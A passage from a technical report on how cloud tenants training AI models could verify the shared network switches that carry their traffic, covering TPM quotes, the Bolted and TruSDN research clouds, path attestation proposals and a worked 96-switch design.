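2. At 14:00, an administrator adds a rule that sends port 60 a copy of every packet bound for the server on port 17.
3. At 14:05, the tenant sends a fresh nonce, and the TPM signs the nonce and the register values.
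4. The tenant verifies the quote with the manufacturer's certificate and finds that every value matches the reference.

The quote is accurate because the switch booted the correct software, which is now doing what the administrator told it to do. The register values would have changed only if the switch had recorded the new rule as a measurement. Rebooting the switch wouldn't reveal the rule either. Under OpenConfig's test plan, the register values should be the same before and after a reboot, and the switch can reload the saved rule after it starts.

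OpenConfig advises owners to measure each switch from the first instruction it runs through the root filesystem, which holds the operating system's files, and to leave out anything that changes at runtime. Measuring settings would give each switch its own expected values and could expose secrets in the boot log. An owner loses little by leaving settings out, because it chose them and has other tools to check them, but a tenant didn't choose them and usually can't see them.

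RFC 9683 doesn't help the tenant here. It says that packets "must not be sent to unauthorized destinations", but the switch's administrator decides which destinations are authorized, and in this example has authorized port 60.

A short recording could be enough to steal a model. Some training setups split the weights among all the servers, so each server fetches almost the whole model from the others during every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is about 140 GB. A 400-gigabit port carries up to 50 GB per second, so port 60 could receive the whole model in about three seconds.

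### Evidence that would reveal the rule

The switch could measure each change to its settings into a TPM register. Fedorkow and colleagues list configuration among the things a device may measure, and suggest recording rare events, such as configuration changes, separately from routine ones. The 14:00 rule would then add an entry that the administrator couldn't remove without rebooting the switch. A TPM 2.0 quote includes a count of resets, so a tenant that asked for quotes regularly would notice the reboot. But the tenant would need to understand every entry, and the operator would have to hide those that concern other customers.

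For device settings, OpenConfig suggests instead that the switch's software check its own settings and that the owner attest that software. In this example, the tenant would first use a quote to confirm that the software is genuine, then have it report its mirroring rules. The report would have to be signed with a key that only the genuine software could use, because otherwise the operator could forge it. OpenConfig mentions a future improvement that could make this possible, in which a switch's connection key would be available only when the TPM's registers hold the right values.

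Neither approach would detect an optical splitter, a passive device that copies the light in a fiber outside the switch. Encryption with keys that only the tenant holds would protect the weights from both the splitter and the mirroring rule. A tenant that can't accept the slowdown from encryption has to rely on evidence about the settings and on the operator's physical security.

### What clouds document for their customers

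Large clouds already give customers signed evidence, but their public attestation guides mostly describe evidence about the customer's own VM. VM attestation covers the VM's software and the processor that protects its memory. Host attestation covers the physical server. Lambda's bare-metal customers, for example, can use the server's TPM for this. Neither kind of attestation covers the switches outside the server.

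In Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, the attester is a workload on a confidential VM. The VM and its host measure the virtual hardware and the software during boot. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes GPU attestation and explains that customers can write and run their own verifier or use Google's. Google Cloud supplies the reference values and policies for Google's verifier. Customers who don't want Google to check itself can choose Intel's Trust Authority, which Google Cloud offers at no charge and Intel describes as independent of the operator. A tenant would benefit from the same choice of verifiers for switches.

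Google also attests the machines in its own data centers. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes an architecture designed to work with TPMs, SPDM and Redfish, standards that also appear on switches. Google wrote it for security executives, architects and auditors. It may help a customer judge Google's methods, but it is not evidence about any particular machine or about the switches that carry that customer's traffic.

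On Azure and AWS, the documented evidence again covers VMs or workloads. Enclaive's *Attestation Azure, GCP and AWS really implement* compares how closely Azure, Google Cloud and AWS follow AMD's format for VM reports, which has fields for the guest's version and the policy it has to meet. Phala's *Attestation Integration* describes software that releases keys after checking an attestation document from AWS's Nitro system or an Intel TDX quote on Google Cloud. Both companies sell confidential-computing products, and neither page is a substitute for the cloud providers' own documents.

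These sources don't establish whether AWS, Azure or Google offers switch evidence through another service or a private contract. They don't cover Oracle, CoreWeave or other companies that rent out GPUs. A tenant of any of these clouds should ask whether the provider will forward a nonce to each leaf and spine switch that carries its traffic, and return each switch's quote with the manufacturer's certificate and the boot log. If the provider replies that it attests all its hosts, the tenant should ask again about the switches.

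## Bolted and TruSDN: research clouds in which tenants run the checks

Two research projects let tenants run the kind of checks that the published procedures for switches leave to the owner. In Bolted, a tenant attests the physical servers it rents before letting them join its network, and in TruSDN it attests the software switches of its virtual network. Both let the tenant do much of this checking without the operator's help, but neither produces evidence about a physical leaf or spine switch.

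### How a server joins a tenant's network in Bolted

Bolted is a design for a bare-metal cloud, which rents out whole servers without a hypervisor. A previous customer or a rogue employee may have altered the firmware on such a server. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) reports that existing bare-metal clouds checked or reinstalled the firmware themselves and gave the tenant no way to confirm the result.

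Bolted splits the operator's usual work among separate programs, most of which a tenant can run for itself:

| Program | What it does | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware Isolation Layer (HIL) | Allocates servers and configures the switches that isolate them | Only the operator |
| Bare Metal Imaging (BMI) | Starts servers from disk images stored on the network | Operator or tenant |
| Keylime | Checks measurements and hands out encryption keys | Operator or tenant |

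The servers also use LinuxBoot, open-source firmware that replaces much of the manufacturer's. A new server goes through six steps:

1. The tenant asks HIL for a server. HIL connects it to an airlock, a network that keeps it away from other servers in case it is infected.
2. The server starts LinuxBoot, either from its own flash memory or over the network, and downloads Keylime's agent. Each program measures the next one into the server's TPM.
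3. The agent sends a TPM quote to the Keylime verifier, which compares it with a list of approved measurements.
4. The tenant's script tells HIL to take the server out of the airlock.
5. If the server failed, HIL puts it in a pool of rejected machines. If it passed, HIL connects it to the tenant's network.
6. The server starts the tenant's operating system, with keys from Keylime for the encrypted disk and network.

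The tenant can read LinuxBoot's source code, compile it and compute the reference hash without relying on anyone else for the value. This works because everyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. It is better than a list signed by the manufacturer, but it covers only part of the firmware. LinuxBoot keeps the manufacturer's earliest startup code and some signed Intel modules, and the operator publishes the expected measurements for those parts.

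The operator also publishes the public endorsement key of each server's TPM, so the tenant can confirm that it received the server it reserved. This protects the tenant from an impostor elsewhere on the network but not from an operator that publishes the wrong key.

### Keylime as the tenant's own verifier

A tenant can run Keylime's verifier in its own office or on a machine in the cloud. The verifier holds the list of approved measurements. A second program, the registrar, records and certifies the keys that the TPMs use to sign their quotes.

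Keylime can keep checking after the server has started. A Linux feature called IMA hashes programs, libraries and important configuration files as the server uses them, and extends a TPM register with each hash. The verifier regularly requests the register's value and the list of hashes. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues tested this by running a script that was not on the approved list. Keylime detected it in under a second, and after about three seconds the other servers had dropped their encrypted connections to that server.

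The tenant didn't have to ask the operator to change any switch settings. A server is part of the tenant's encrypted network only while the other servers accept its key, so the tenant can remove it by revoking that key, even if the switches still deliver its packets.

### What a distrustful tenant still accepts

Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues illustrate the choices with three customers. Alice, a graduate student, wants speed and skips attestation. Bob, a professor, trusts the operator but not the other tenants, so he uses the operator's attestation service and relies on HIL to keep his traffic separate. Charlie wants to trust the operator as little as possible, so he runs his own Keylime and provisioning service and encrypts his disks and network traffic.

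Even Charlie can't run HIL, because it controls the physical switches that all the tenants share. *A Secure Cloud with Minimal Provider Trust* (Mosayyebzadeh, Ravago and colleagues, 2019), a paper on an earlier prototype, therefore leaves HIL with the operator. HIL isolates tenants with VLANs, a standard way to divide one physical network into several separate ones, and it is the only service tenants share that nobody attests.

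The researchers kept HIL to about 3,000 lines of open-source code so that tenants could inspect it. But Charlie can't tell whether the operator runs the published code. Attesting the machine that runs HIL would help a little, but an administrator could still bypass HIL to change the switches, as with Fabric Manager.

Suppose HIL attaches a stranger's server to the wrong VLAN. If the VLAN is Bob's, the stranger can attack Bob's servers directly and may be able to intercept their traffic. If it is Charlie's, the servers reject the stranger's packets and the stranger can't read any intercepted traffic, because Charlie encrypts packets between servers using the IPsec standard and the stranger doesn't have the keys.

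Encryption leaves Charlie with the usual gaps in availability and traffic patterns, although he can disguise the patterns with extra traffic.

The servers are a more serious weakness. Bolted could not attest the firmware of network cards, GPUs or management controllers, and Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues assume that the operator cannot replace a server's firmware remotely through its management controller. They also assume that the operator guards the building and divides sensitive duties among its staff, so that no one person can both alter the firmware and change the published measurements. These assumptions suit an honest operator with a malicious employee. If the operator is dishonest, Charlie's encryption still hides his data from the switches, but the operator could try to steal the keys from his servers.

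### The cost of checking and encrypting

Attestation added little time to server setup. With LinuxBoot in flash memory, Bolted set up a server in under three minutes without attestation and under four with it. On ordinary firmware, a setup like Charlie's took about seven minutes, which was still less than the provisioning program Foreman took with no security checks.

Encryption added much more overhead. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues ran most of their tests on 16 servers with a 10-gigabit network. These servers had no TPMs, so the researchers emulated the chips in software and imitated their delays.

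| Test | Effect of encryption |
|---|---|
| Data transfer between two servers | Almost half the bandwidth lost |
| Scientific program with little communication (EP) | About 18% slower |
| Scientific program with heavy communication (CG) | About 200% slower, so it takes three times as long |
| Sorting 260 GB across 16 servers (TeraSort) | About 30% slower |
| File operations in a virtual machine | About 50% worse |

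Large training runs exchange gradients at every step, so this kind of encryption would probably put them nearer the high-overhead end. In the transfer test, encryption used 60% to 80% of a processor core to move roughly 5 gigabits per second. If processor use grew in proportion to speed, a 400-gigabit connection would need about 48 to 64 such cores. Newer processors are faster, but software encryption is still a poor fit for the 256-server cluster in the earlier example.

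Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues mention network cards that encrypt in hardware as one way to improve performance. A tenant that uses such a card has to give it the encryption keys, but the operator normally chooses its firmware. In 2019 there was no standard, working method for attesting that firmware to an outsider. Several generations of NVIDIA's cards can now sign firmware measurements, so Charlie should today ask for the signed measurements before handing over the keys.

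### TruSDN and its software switches

Many clouds give each tenant a virtual network, which looks private but shares cables and switches with other tenants. Part of this network is made up of software switches, which are programs on the host servers that pass packets between virtual machines and out to the physical network. A central program called a network controller sets where the switches send each kind of packet. This arrangement is called software-defined networking, or SDN.

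*TruSDN* (Paladi and Gehrmann, 2017) presents a design that lets the tenant verify those software switches. It uses "switch" to mean only software switches, and it does not cover the control of physical switches or the routing of traffic between hosts.

Paladi and Gehrmann assume an adversary with roughly the powers of a cloud administrator working remotely. It can read, record, forge, drop and replay any packet. It also controls the hosts' operating systems and hypervisors, and all their hardware except the processors. They also assume that the tenant's controller runs on a platform the tenant fully trusts. They exclude denial of service and attacks that measure a processor's power use, and leave some other attacks on enclaves to existing countermeasures.

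TruSDN protects a software switch from its host by running the switch in an Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from all other software, including the operating system. The processor measures the code as it loads and can later sign a report of that measurement.

A switch joins the network as follows:

1. The tenant's controller asks a host to create an enclave containing the switch program.
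2. The controller sends a nonce. The enclave generates a public and a private key and puts a hash of the public key in its report.
3. A special Intel enclave on the same host, the quoting enclave, signs the report.
4. The controller checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
5. If both are right, the controller sends the switch its encryption keys and adds it to the map of the network.
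6. The controller installs the forwarding rules over an encrypted connection.

The host relays every message, so without the hash in step 2 it could substitute its own public key and read the keys the controller sends in step 5.

### How TruSDN distributes its keys

Each enrolled switch *i* receives two keys. One, *Kᵢ*, protects its conversation with the controller. The other, *K*, belongs to all the tenant's switches in the same part of the network and protects traffic between them. The controller creates two temporary keys, *T₁* and *T₂*, and sends three items:

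- *m* = Enc(*T₁*, (*Kᵢ*, *K*)), the two lasting keys encrypted with *T₁*
- MAC(*T₂*, *m*), a code that reveals any change to *m*
- the two temporary keys, encrypted with the enclave's public key

Only the enclave has the private key, so only it can recover *T₁* and *T₂* and then open the rest.

The tenant's own programs also run in attested enclaves. When one program first contacts another, the local switch has no rule for the packet and forwards it to the controller. The controller generates a new 256-bit key, sends it to both programs and installs a rule. The programs then encrypt their connection with that key, so the switches can forward the packets but cannot read their contents. The controller has the key and could inspect the traffic, which is acceptable because the tenant runs the controller.

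### Defending against cuckoo attacks

A cuckoo attack is the counterpart here to relay and substitution, the attack with switch trays P and Q. Malware on the tenant's host forwards the controller's attestation requests to an enclave on a machine in the attacker's possession. That machine returns correct responses, but the attacker can take it apart and extract the keys.

Paladi and Gehrmann's defense uses EPID, Intel's group signature scheme for SGX. An EPID signature proves that a genuine processor signed, normally without identifying which one. Each processor has a secret number *f*, and its signature includes *B*ᶠ for a chosen base *B*. If a processor signs twice with the same base, both signatures contain the same value, so a verifier can tell that they came from the same machine without learning *f*.

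The operator would attest every machine in its data center with one base and publish the signatures. The tenant would then ask the enclave to sign with the same base and look for a match among the published signatures. An attacker's machine outside the data center would have no match.

The list is the weak point, because a dishonest operator could include a machine from its own laboratory, just as Bolted's operator could publish the endorsement key of the wrong server. Paladi and Gehrmann also did not test the method, because the software they used for their prototype did not support EPID.

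### What TruSDN's measurements show

SGX machines were not publicly available when Paladi and Gehrmann built the prototype, so they used OpenSGX, an emulator. Their median results over 1,000 trials were:

| Measurement | Without TruSDN | With TruSDN |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip for a small message between controller and switch | 0.7 ms | 0.8 ms |
| First packet of a new connection | 3.38 ms | 5.14 ms |
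| Setting up an encrypted session | 67.48 ms | 66.53 ms |

The extra delay on the first packet comes mostly from creating and delivering the key. It would hardly affect a training job that keeps its connections open for days. Session setup was slightly faster because the two programs already shared a key and could skip some slow public-key calculations.

But the emulator couldn't measure how quickly a switch forwards packets inside a real enclave, the figure a tenant moving gradients would most want. Paladi and Gehrmann acknowledge that an accurate measurement would require real hardware.

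### Where the physical spine fits in

In both designs, the tenant's evidence covers only the two ends of a packet's route and none of the operator's physical switches in between:

| | Bolted | TruSDN |
|---|---|---|
| What the tenant attests | Servers | Software switches and the programs that use them |
| What signs the evidence | The server's TPM | Intel's quoting enclave on the host |
| Who configures the spine | The operator, through HIL | Outside the design |
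| Evidence from the spine | None | None |
| Protection for data crossing the spine | Encryption between servers | Encryption between programs and between software switches |

In a training cluster, Bolted's approach is more useful to a tenant than TruSDN's. TruSDN attests software switches on the host, but the network card often reads gradients straight from GPU memory, so they never pass through those switches. Bolted lets the tenant encrypt traffic between attested servers, whatever path the packets take. If the encryption holds, evidence from the spine switches would mainly help explain failures, much as switch evidence would for encrypted NVLink traffic.

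TruSDN's enclaves would be hard to move into a physical switch, where a specialized chip forwards the packets. An enclave on the switch's CPU could protect the forwarding rules but couldn't prove that the chip follows them. Keylime would be easier to move because it needs only Linux and a TPM, which many switches have. The operator would still have to let the tenant's verifier receive the evidence.

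### What became of TruSDN

Later work put less of the switch inside the enclave. Paladi, Karlsson and Elbashir (2018), in *Trust Anchors in Software Defined Networks*, protected only credentials and encryption data, and reported a negligible slowdown. Medina, Paladiy and Arlosz (2019), in *Protecting OpenFlow using Intel SGX*, moved only the tables of forwarding rules into an enclave. A smaller enclave is more practical, but a tenant that attests it learns nothing about the rest of the switch program, which still handles the packets.

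The SGX hardware was also a problem. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues had already cited its security flaws on machines shared by several tenants as one reason to rent whole servers. In *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures*, Sfyrakis and Gross (2020) criticized SGX attestation as a closed system under Intel's control. Others had tried to build independent attestation services, but these still needed an Intel enclave as a local certificate authority. Something like TruSDN is now simpler to build with confidential VMs, where a tenant can run an ordinary software switch without splitting it into protected and unprotected parts.

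### What became of Bolted and Keylime

Red Hat Research reports that HIL and BMI developed into Elastic Secure Infrastructure (ESI). ESI uses OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform. ESI's developers changed Ironic, OpenStack's service for physical servers, so that one organization can lease its servers to another. Kumar's *The elastic bare metal cloud is here* describes a pilot that started in a Massachusetts data center in 2021. Leasing worked, but attestation was still a planned feature.

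The plan for attestation in Ironic also gave control back to the operator. In OpenStack's *Attestation Interface and Keylime Integration*, the operator sets up the Keylime verifier, and Ironic treats the attestation service as always trustworthy. One purpose is to let an owner check on an untrustworthy customer, the reverse of Charlie's problem. The plan calls it "theoretically possible" for customers to bring their own Keylime, but Keylime lacked features needed to automate this.

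Even that version stalled. In January 2026, Jung asked OpenStack's developers whether anyone was working on attestation (*Attestation service for confidential VMs*, 2026). Julia Kreger replied that somebody had written patches to connect Keylime to Ironic, but had then moved to other work and left them unfinished. Another developer pointed out that a customer who distrusts the operator gains nothing from a verifier the operator runs.

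A tenant can still set up Keylime by hand, and ESI has a guide to running it on leased servers, independently of Ironic. The servers need TPM 2.0, because Keylime no longer supports TPM 1.2. The guide tells users whose TPMs lack an endorsement certificate to turn off the check for it. For a tenant that distrusts the operator, turning it off is risky, because Keylime could then accept fake quotes like the laptop's for spine switch 7.

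Keylime has lasted longer than the cloud it served. It is now a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, and SUSE's *Remote attestation using Keylime* documents it for a commercial version of Linux. According to *Secure Push Attestation with Extensible REST APIs*, a FOSDEM talk, Keylime's verifier used to contact each machine through an open port, but in the new push mode the machine sends its evidence to the verifier. An operator might accept push mode more readily on a shared switch, because the switch could report to a tenant's verifier without letting the tenant connect to the switch.

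## Proposals in which the network answers for itself

Bolted and TruSDN let a tenant check servers and software switches, but not the operator's physical switches. Other proposals cover physical switches and give the tenant one answer about a whole network, or about the route a packet takes through it, instead of hundreds of separate reports. These proposals come from a patent application, a university prototype, expired standards drafts and a master's thesis, so they are better evidence that a cloud could build such a system than that a tenant can rent one.

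### Cisco's enclave manager

*Network Enclave Attestation for Network and Compute Devices* (Ward, Rodgers and colleagues, 2021), a patent application that Cisco filed in March 2020, describes a design for a program that reports on the security of a whole network. The application includes no test results, and Cisco could have filed it without building the program.

An enclave in this design is a group of servers, switches and routers that share security rules, and is unrelated to an SGX enclave. A program called the enclave manager collects evidence from every device in the group and answers requests from administrators, other users or the devices themselves. A tenant could be one of the other users if the operator allowed it.

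Suppose an operator has 40 switches in an enclave and lets a tenant send requests. One request would go roughly as follows:

1. The tenant lists what it wants to know, such as the switches' boot state, known vulnerabilities and changes to settings. It can ask for the underlying data or only a summary, and here it asks for a summary.
2. The manager looks for stored results that answer the request, and collects new data for whatever is missing.
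3. Each switch supplies a signed token containing its boot measurements. The manager compares these with known good values for that type of device.
4. The manager reads the manufacturer's security bulletins and checks whether any switch has a vulnerable feature turned on.
5. It compares each switch's settings with an approved copy.
6. It looks for odd behavior that the measurements might miss, such as unusual power use or a sudden change in traffic.
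7. It returns a table of results, together with an attestation of its own software.

The table might show that 38 switches passed, one runs an old release with the vulnerable feature turned off, and another has settings that differ from the approved copy. Boot measurements alone could reveal the old release, but not whether the vulnerable feature is on.

The settings comparison could catch the 14:00 mirroring rule from the earlier example, which copies a server's packets to port 60. But in some versions of the design, the manager ignores differences below a threshold, so it could miss a single extra rule. A dishonest operator could also add the rule to the approved copy so that the two match. The tenant should also ask when the manager collected its data, because a result stored at noon would not include the rule.

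### Is a summary enough?

With a summary, the tenant doesn't have to interpret 40 boot logs, and customers can't see each other's settings. But a summary on its own gives the tenant no evidence to check, and an intruder who had taken over the operator's systems could make the manager return a passing table whatever the switches reported.

Attesting the manager helps, as long as it signs the table with a key that only the attested program can use.

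An enclave manager's attestation also has to cover the moment when it produced the table. Otherwise, an intruder could use an altered manager to produce the table, then put the genuine one back before the check. *A case for remote attestation in programmable dataplanes* (Sultana, Shands and Yegneswaran, 2022) proposed attestation for programmable switches. In slides on that work, Sultana and colleagues give the example of a bank that checks a customer's computer. A monitoring program checks the browser extensions, and antivirus software checks the monitoring program. An attacker can run an altered monitor that approves the extensions, then restore the genuine monitor before the antivirus software checks it.

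Even an honest manager depends on correct inputs. It can get signed reference values from the manufacturer, but only the operator can say which settings it meant to use. If the approved copy is wrong, the manager will correctly report that a bad switch matches it.

The manager could instead attach the switches' signed evidence to the table. If the switches signed the tenant's own nonce, the tenant could check their boot state without trusting the manager. The manager could still leave a switch out, because valid evidence from 39 switches looks complete to a tenant that doesn't know there are 40.

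An outside auditor is a compromise between these options. *FABRID* (2023), a design for routing traffic between separately run networks, suggests that a network could give its attestation results to a trusted third party. The third party would check the results and send users a signed statement without passing on the results.

| What the tenant receives | What a dishonest operator could still falsify |
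|---|---|
| A summary only | Everything in it |
| A summary from an attested manager | The approved settings, the list of switches and any reference values the manufacturer didn't sign |
| A summary with signed evidence attached | Findings about settings and the list of switches |
| An outside auditor's statement | Whatever the auditor takes on the operator's word, such as the list of switches |

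None of these replies shows that the tenant's packets pass through the listed switches. *FABRID* acknowledges that attesting routers can show that a suitable path exists, but not that traffic uses it.

### Showing that two switches are connected

Ward and colleagues connect evidence from separate devices using MACsec, a standard that encrypts traffic between neighbors on an Ethernet network. If leaf switch 3 and spine switch 7 set up a MACsec session, each puts a reference to that session in its token and signs the token with its attestation key. A verifier that finds the same session in both tokens can conclude that the two switches are neighbors.

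The conclusion holds if only those two switches have the session key, because any packet that spine 7 can decrypt must then have come from leaf 3. Another device may be on the cable between them, but it carries only encrypted data, so Ward and colleagues don't need to identify or attest it.

This makes relay and substitution harder. A clean switch in a storeroom has no session with leaf 3, so it can't produce a token that matches leaf 3's. A tenant could extend the chain to its own servers if their network cards also had MACsec sessions with the leaves. Each server would then identify its leaf, each leaf its spines, and so on to the server at the other end. The topology check on Hopper servers works similarly, using the identifiers of GPUs and NVSwitches.

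A dishonest operator could get around the MACsec check in several ways. For example, MACsec lets an administrator configure keys by hand, so the operator could give a copy of the key to a machine in the middle. To prevent this, the switches must generate the key themselves, and their attested software must not reveal it.

The operator could also connect the clean storeroom switch to leaf 3 with a real cable. Both switches would then sign accurate tokens proving that the link exists, but the operator could still have leaf 3 send the tenant's packets through a different port to an altered spine.

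MACsec also protects data only between switches. Each switch decrypts the packets it receives and encrypts them again for the next link. The mirroring rule on the leaf would therefore still send readable packets to port 60 unless the tenant's servers had encrypted them first.

### Tracing a packet

Path tracing addresses the operator's choice of route. In Ward and colleagues' design, each switch that forwards a packet updates a digest carried inside it. The new digest is

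*d*′ = H(*d* ‖ H(*t* ‖ *n*)),

where *d* is the old digest, *t* is the switch's validation token and *n* is a number that changes with every packet. The calculation resembles the way a TPM extends a register, so the result depends on every switch and on their order.

Suppose a gradient packet should pass through leaf 3, spine 7 and leaf 9. A verifier that knows the three switches' tokens can calculate the digest the packet should have at the end. If the packet went through spine 8 instead, the digest would differ.

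With the common hash function SHA-256, the digest is 32 bytes, less than 1% of a 4,096-byte packet. Computing it is harder, because a 400-gigabit port can carry about 12 million packets of that size per second and the switch would have to calculate new hashes for each one. An operator would therefore more likely trace a small sample of packets.

A tenant that suspects the operator shouldn't rely on this formula, because it contains no secret key. Anyone who has the tokens and the packet's number can calculate the right digest. The operator could send the packet through an altered spine and have that spine write the digest that spine 7 would have written. A code would be harder to fake if each switch calculated it with its own secret key. *Path Verification for Controllable Routing* (Holland, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, takes this approach on programmable switches, with a key exchange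 for each hop.

Secret keys still wouldn't reveal that a switch had copied a packet. Participants at a March 2025 meeting on path attestation agreed that it can show that traffic passed through a node, but not that it avoided all others, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). If spine 7 forwards a packet properly and also sends a duplicate to a recording machine, the original still arrives with a correct digest.

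### Challenges from the servers at each end

Sultana and colleagues propose letting the machines that send and receive traffic request evidence from the switches between them. A programmable switch runs a program that determines how it processes packets. An operator can add features cheaply by changing that program, but an intruder can also change it to alter what the switch does.

*A Case for Remote Attestation in Programmable Dataplanes* was inspired by the "Athens Affair", in which attackers secretly altered programmable telephone equipment to turn on its wiretapping features. They listened to Greece's prime minister and at least 100 other senior officials, and the victims found out only because an upgrade caused a visible malfunction. The paper lists data center tenants among those who could benefit from attestation.

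In *Testbed Evaluation of an Attestation-Capable, Programmable Software Switch*, Wolosewicz, Shyamkumar and Sultana describe a working version. A server sends a challenge, and the switch adds evidence about its configuration to the packets it forwards. A verifier checks the evidence and sends the servers the result. The evidence travels in an IPv6 hop-by-hop header, an optional part of a packet that routers along the way can read and change. According to the research testbed FABRIC, earlier ways of encoding the evidence sometimes made packets unreadable to the receiving server.

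The switch produces the evidence outside both the packet-processing program and the software that controls it, so an intruder who loads a malicious program can't make that program report itself as the approved one. This evidence is more useful to a tenant than boot measurements, because an intruder can replace the program long after the switch has started.

The tenant also wouldn't need a login to the management network, because the evidence arrives with the tenant's own traffic. The tenant might not know which switches its packets will cross, so Sultana and colleagues want a policy language that can apply one rule to every switch on an unknown path. They propose combining Copland, a language for describing attestations, with NetKAT, a language for reasoning about how networks forward packets.

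The prototype is a modified version of BMv2, an open-source program that simulates a programmable switch. A demonstration notebook by Wolosewicz and colleagues sets up two servers connected by one switch, which runs on a virtual machine with eight processor cores. Illinois Tech says the researchers measured the switch's throughput on a university testbed and on FABRIC, but its project page and the slides give no figures. Even high throughput would be weak evidence about a data center, because a simulator doesn't forward packets the way a hardware chip does at 400 gigabits per second.

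The protection depends on the part of the switch that creates the evidence. An operator that can replace the whole switch program can replace that part too, and then report any configuration it likes. The tenant would need a hardware root of trust to show that the evidence-producing code is genuine. The operator could also recognize packets that carry a challenge and send only those through a clean switch. Hiding the challenges among ordinary packets would be difficult because the switches have to find them.

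The same group also built a version for switches that can't produce such evidence. It treats the switch as a black box, and programmable network cards elsewhere in the network regularly request its configuration and check the response. An operator could add this without replacing its switches. But the check relies on the switch's own report, so a switch with altered software could return the approved configuration.

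### Routing around switches that fail

Reporting a bad switch to the tenant doesn't stop packets from crossing it. Birkholz, Voit and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Path Routing*, describe a network that stops sending sensitive traffic through a switch or router when it fails a check. The customer names the addresses whose traffic needs this protection. For each link, the process has six steps:

1. A router sends a TPM quote to a verifier.
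2. The verifier grades the router's hardware, identity and software, and possibly its settings. It signs the grades and returns them to the router.
3. A neighboring router sends a nonce when the two authenticate their link, using MACsec or a related standard.
4. The first router replies with a "stamped passport", which contains the verifier's grades and a new TPM quote over the nonce.
5. The neighbor checks both signatures and compares the new quote with the one the verifier saw. The TPM's counters reveal whether the router has rebooted in between.
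6. If the result is good enough, the neighbor adds the link to the trusted part of the network. The routing protocol tells the other routers, which send sensitive traffic only over trusted links.

The grades carry more information than a pass or fail. For example, the verifier gives a warning for genuine firmware with a known flaw and a failing grade for firmware it should recognize but doesn't. An operator could accept warnings for ordinary customers' traffic but not for a developer's training traffic.

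If an intruder altered spine 7, neighboring switches would stop sending the tenant's gradients through it, without anyone having to read a report. The gradients would take other spines, so training might slow down but wouldn't have to stop. However, Birkholz and colleagues warn that a compromised router can detect that other routers are bypassing it, which would alert the intruder.

A dishonest operator could defeat the arrangement. The relying parties are the operator's own routers, and the tenant receives neither the passports nor the quotes. The operator can choose a lenient verifier, change the routers' policies or leave the tenant's addresses off the protected list. The verifier must grade hardware, identity and software, but doesn't have to grade settings, so the 14:00 mirroring rule could pass unnoticed.

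The proposal was also unfinished when Birkholz and colleagues let it expire in January 2026. One section of the last version contains only the word "foo". One check requires the old and new measurements to match, but a later one seems to tolerate a mismatch for a limited time. An implementer would have to decide which to follow, and tolerating the mismatch would let an intruder briefly use an altered router.

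### Sending the result to the customer

*Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (NASR) Architecture* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the customer a larger role. The customer requests a path that meets its security requirements. The operator's control software, called the orchestrator, chooses suitable devices and sends a blank evidence form along the path. Each device adds its own evidence, and a verifier checks the completed form and produces a result for the customer. Once the service is running, the devices also create proofs that traffic is still taking the path.

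The verifier can belong to the operator or to an outside company, such as the switch manufacturer. In one version, the result goes through the orchestrator, which also writes a report comparing the service provided with the one requested. A tenant should therefore insist on an outside verifier and on receiving its signed result.

Customers with an attesting device on their own premises may also start the evidence request themselves. In a cluster, a tenant's attested server might serve as that device. The tenant would then choose the request and receive the answer on machines it controls, although the operator's switches would still carry both.

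Participants at the March 2025 meeting voted 84 to 11 that the IETF was the right place to address the problem, but 47 said the problem was tractable and 52 said it wasn't. They rejected the proposed charter for a working group by 57 votes to 34. An IETF area director suggested first doing as much of the work as possible in the existing group on remote attestation. The architecture draft by Liu and colleagues expired that September.

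According to the minutes, somebody asked about lawful interception and was told that attestation can confirm that a router does what it is supposed to do, including interception if that is part of its job. The network's owner decides what the job is. Attestation might have exposed the Athens wiretap, which the attackers installed without permission, but it would not alert a tenant to a wiretap that the operator had ordered.

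### Measuring settings with SONiC and Keylime

In his master's thesis from Turin, *Network Path Attestation*, Torrisi (2025) built a check on a switch's settings as well as its boot software, which is one component that trusted path routing needs. The check uses SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches, with a TPM and Keylime, which began as a tool that tenants could run themselves.

A program on the switch collects settings such as addresses, routing tables and firewall rules. It converts them to a standard form, so that the same settings always give the same hash, and extends TPM register 12 with that hash. Keylime can detect a changed hash, but the hash doesn't show which settings changed, so Torrisi added a second check that compares the old and new settings and lists the differences. An administrator can then tell an expected update from a suspicious one.

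Torrisi tested a normal attestation and one after a change to the network. He also tested how network complexity affects measurement time and how much the additional check slows attestation. His manual sets up SONiC with a TPM emulator, so the timings may not include the delay of a physical chip.

If the program also covered mirroring rules, it would catch the one from 14:00. But the program runs on a switch the operator administers, and any software with access to the TPM can extend register 12. A dishonest administrator could reboot the switch, stop the program and record the hash of the approved settings while running different ones. Keylime's checks on running programs should make this harder if the tenant's policy covers the measuring program and everything that can use the TPM.

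To recalculate the hash, a tenant needs every setting it covers, which on a shared switch includes other customers' routes and firewall rules. Without all of these settings, the tenant can see that something changed but has to rely on the operator to say what the settings are.

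## A worked design: checking 96 shared switches for one tenant

As far as public documents show, no cloud lets a tenant check every leaf and spine switch that might carry its traffic. Most of the parts for such a service already exist, though. The following hypothetical design combines TPM quotes with manufacturers' certificates and reference values. The operator forwards the messages, so tenants don't need access to the management network.

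The fabric has 96 switches, 64 leaves and 32 spines, with 64 ports each. Each leaf uses 32 ports for servers and connects the other 32 to the spines, one per spine. That gives 64 × 32 = 2,048 server ports, enough for 256 servers with eight GPUs each and one port per GPU. Thirty-two tenants share the fabric, and the tenant in this example rents 64 of the servers, with 512 GPUs in total.

If those servers fill whole leaves, four to a leaf, the tenant's packets use 16 leaves and may cross any of the 32 spines. The tenant could check only those 48 switches, but checking all 96 is simpler because the list stays the same when a repair moves one of the tenant's servers to another leaf.

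### Setting up the checks

Before the first check, the operator gives the tenant a list of the 96 switches, with each switch's serial number, role (leaf or spine) and manufacturer's certificate for its attestation key. The tenant confirms that every certificate chains to the manufacturer's root certificate and that no two contain the same key.

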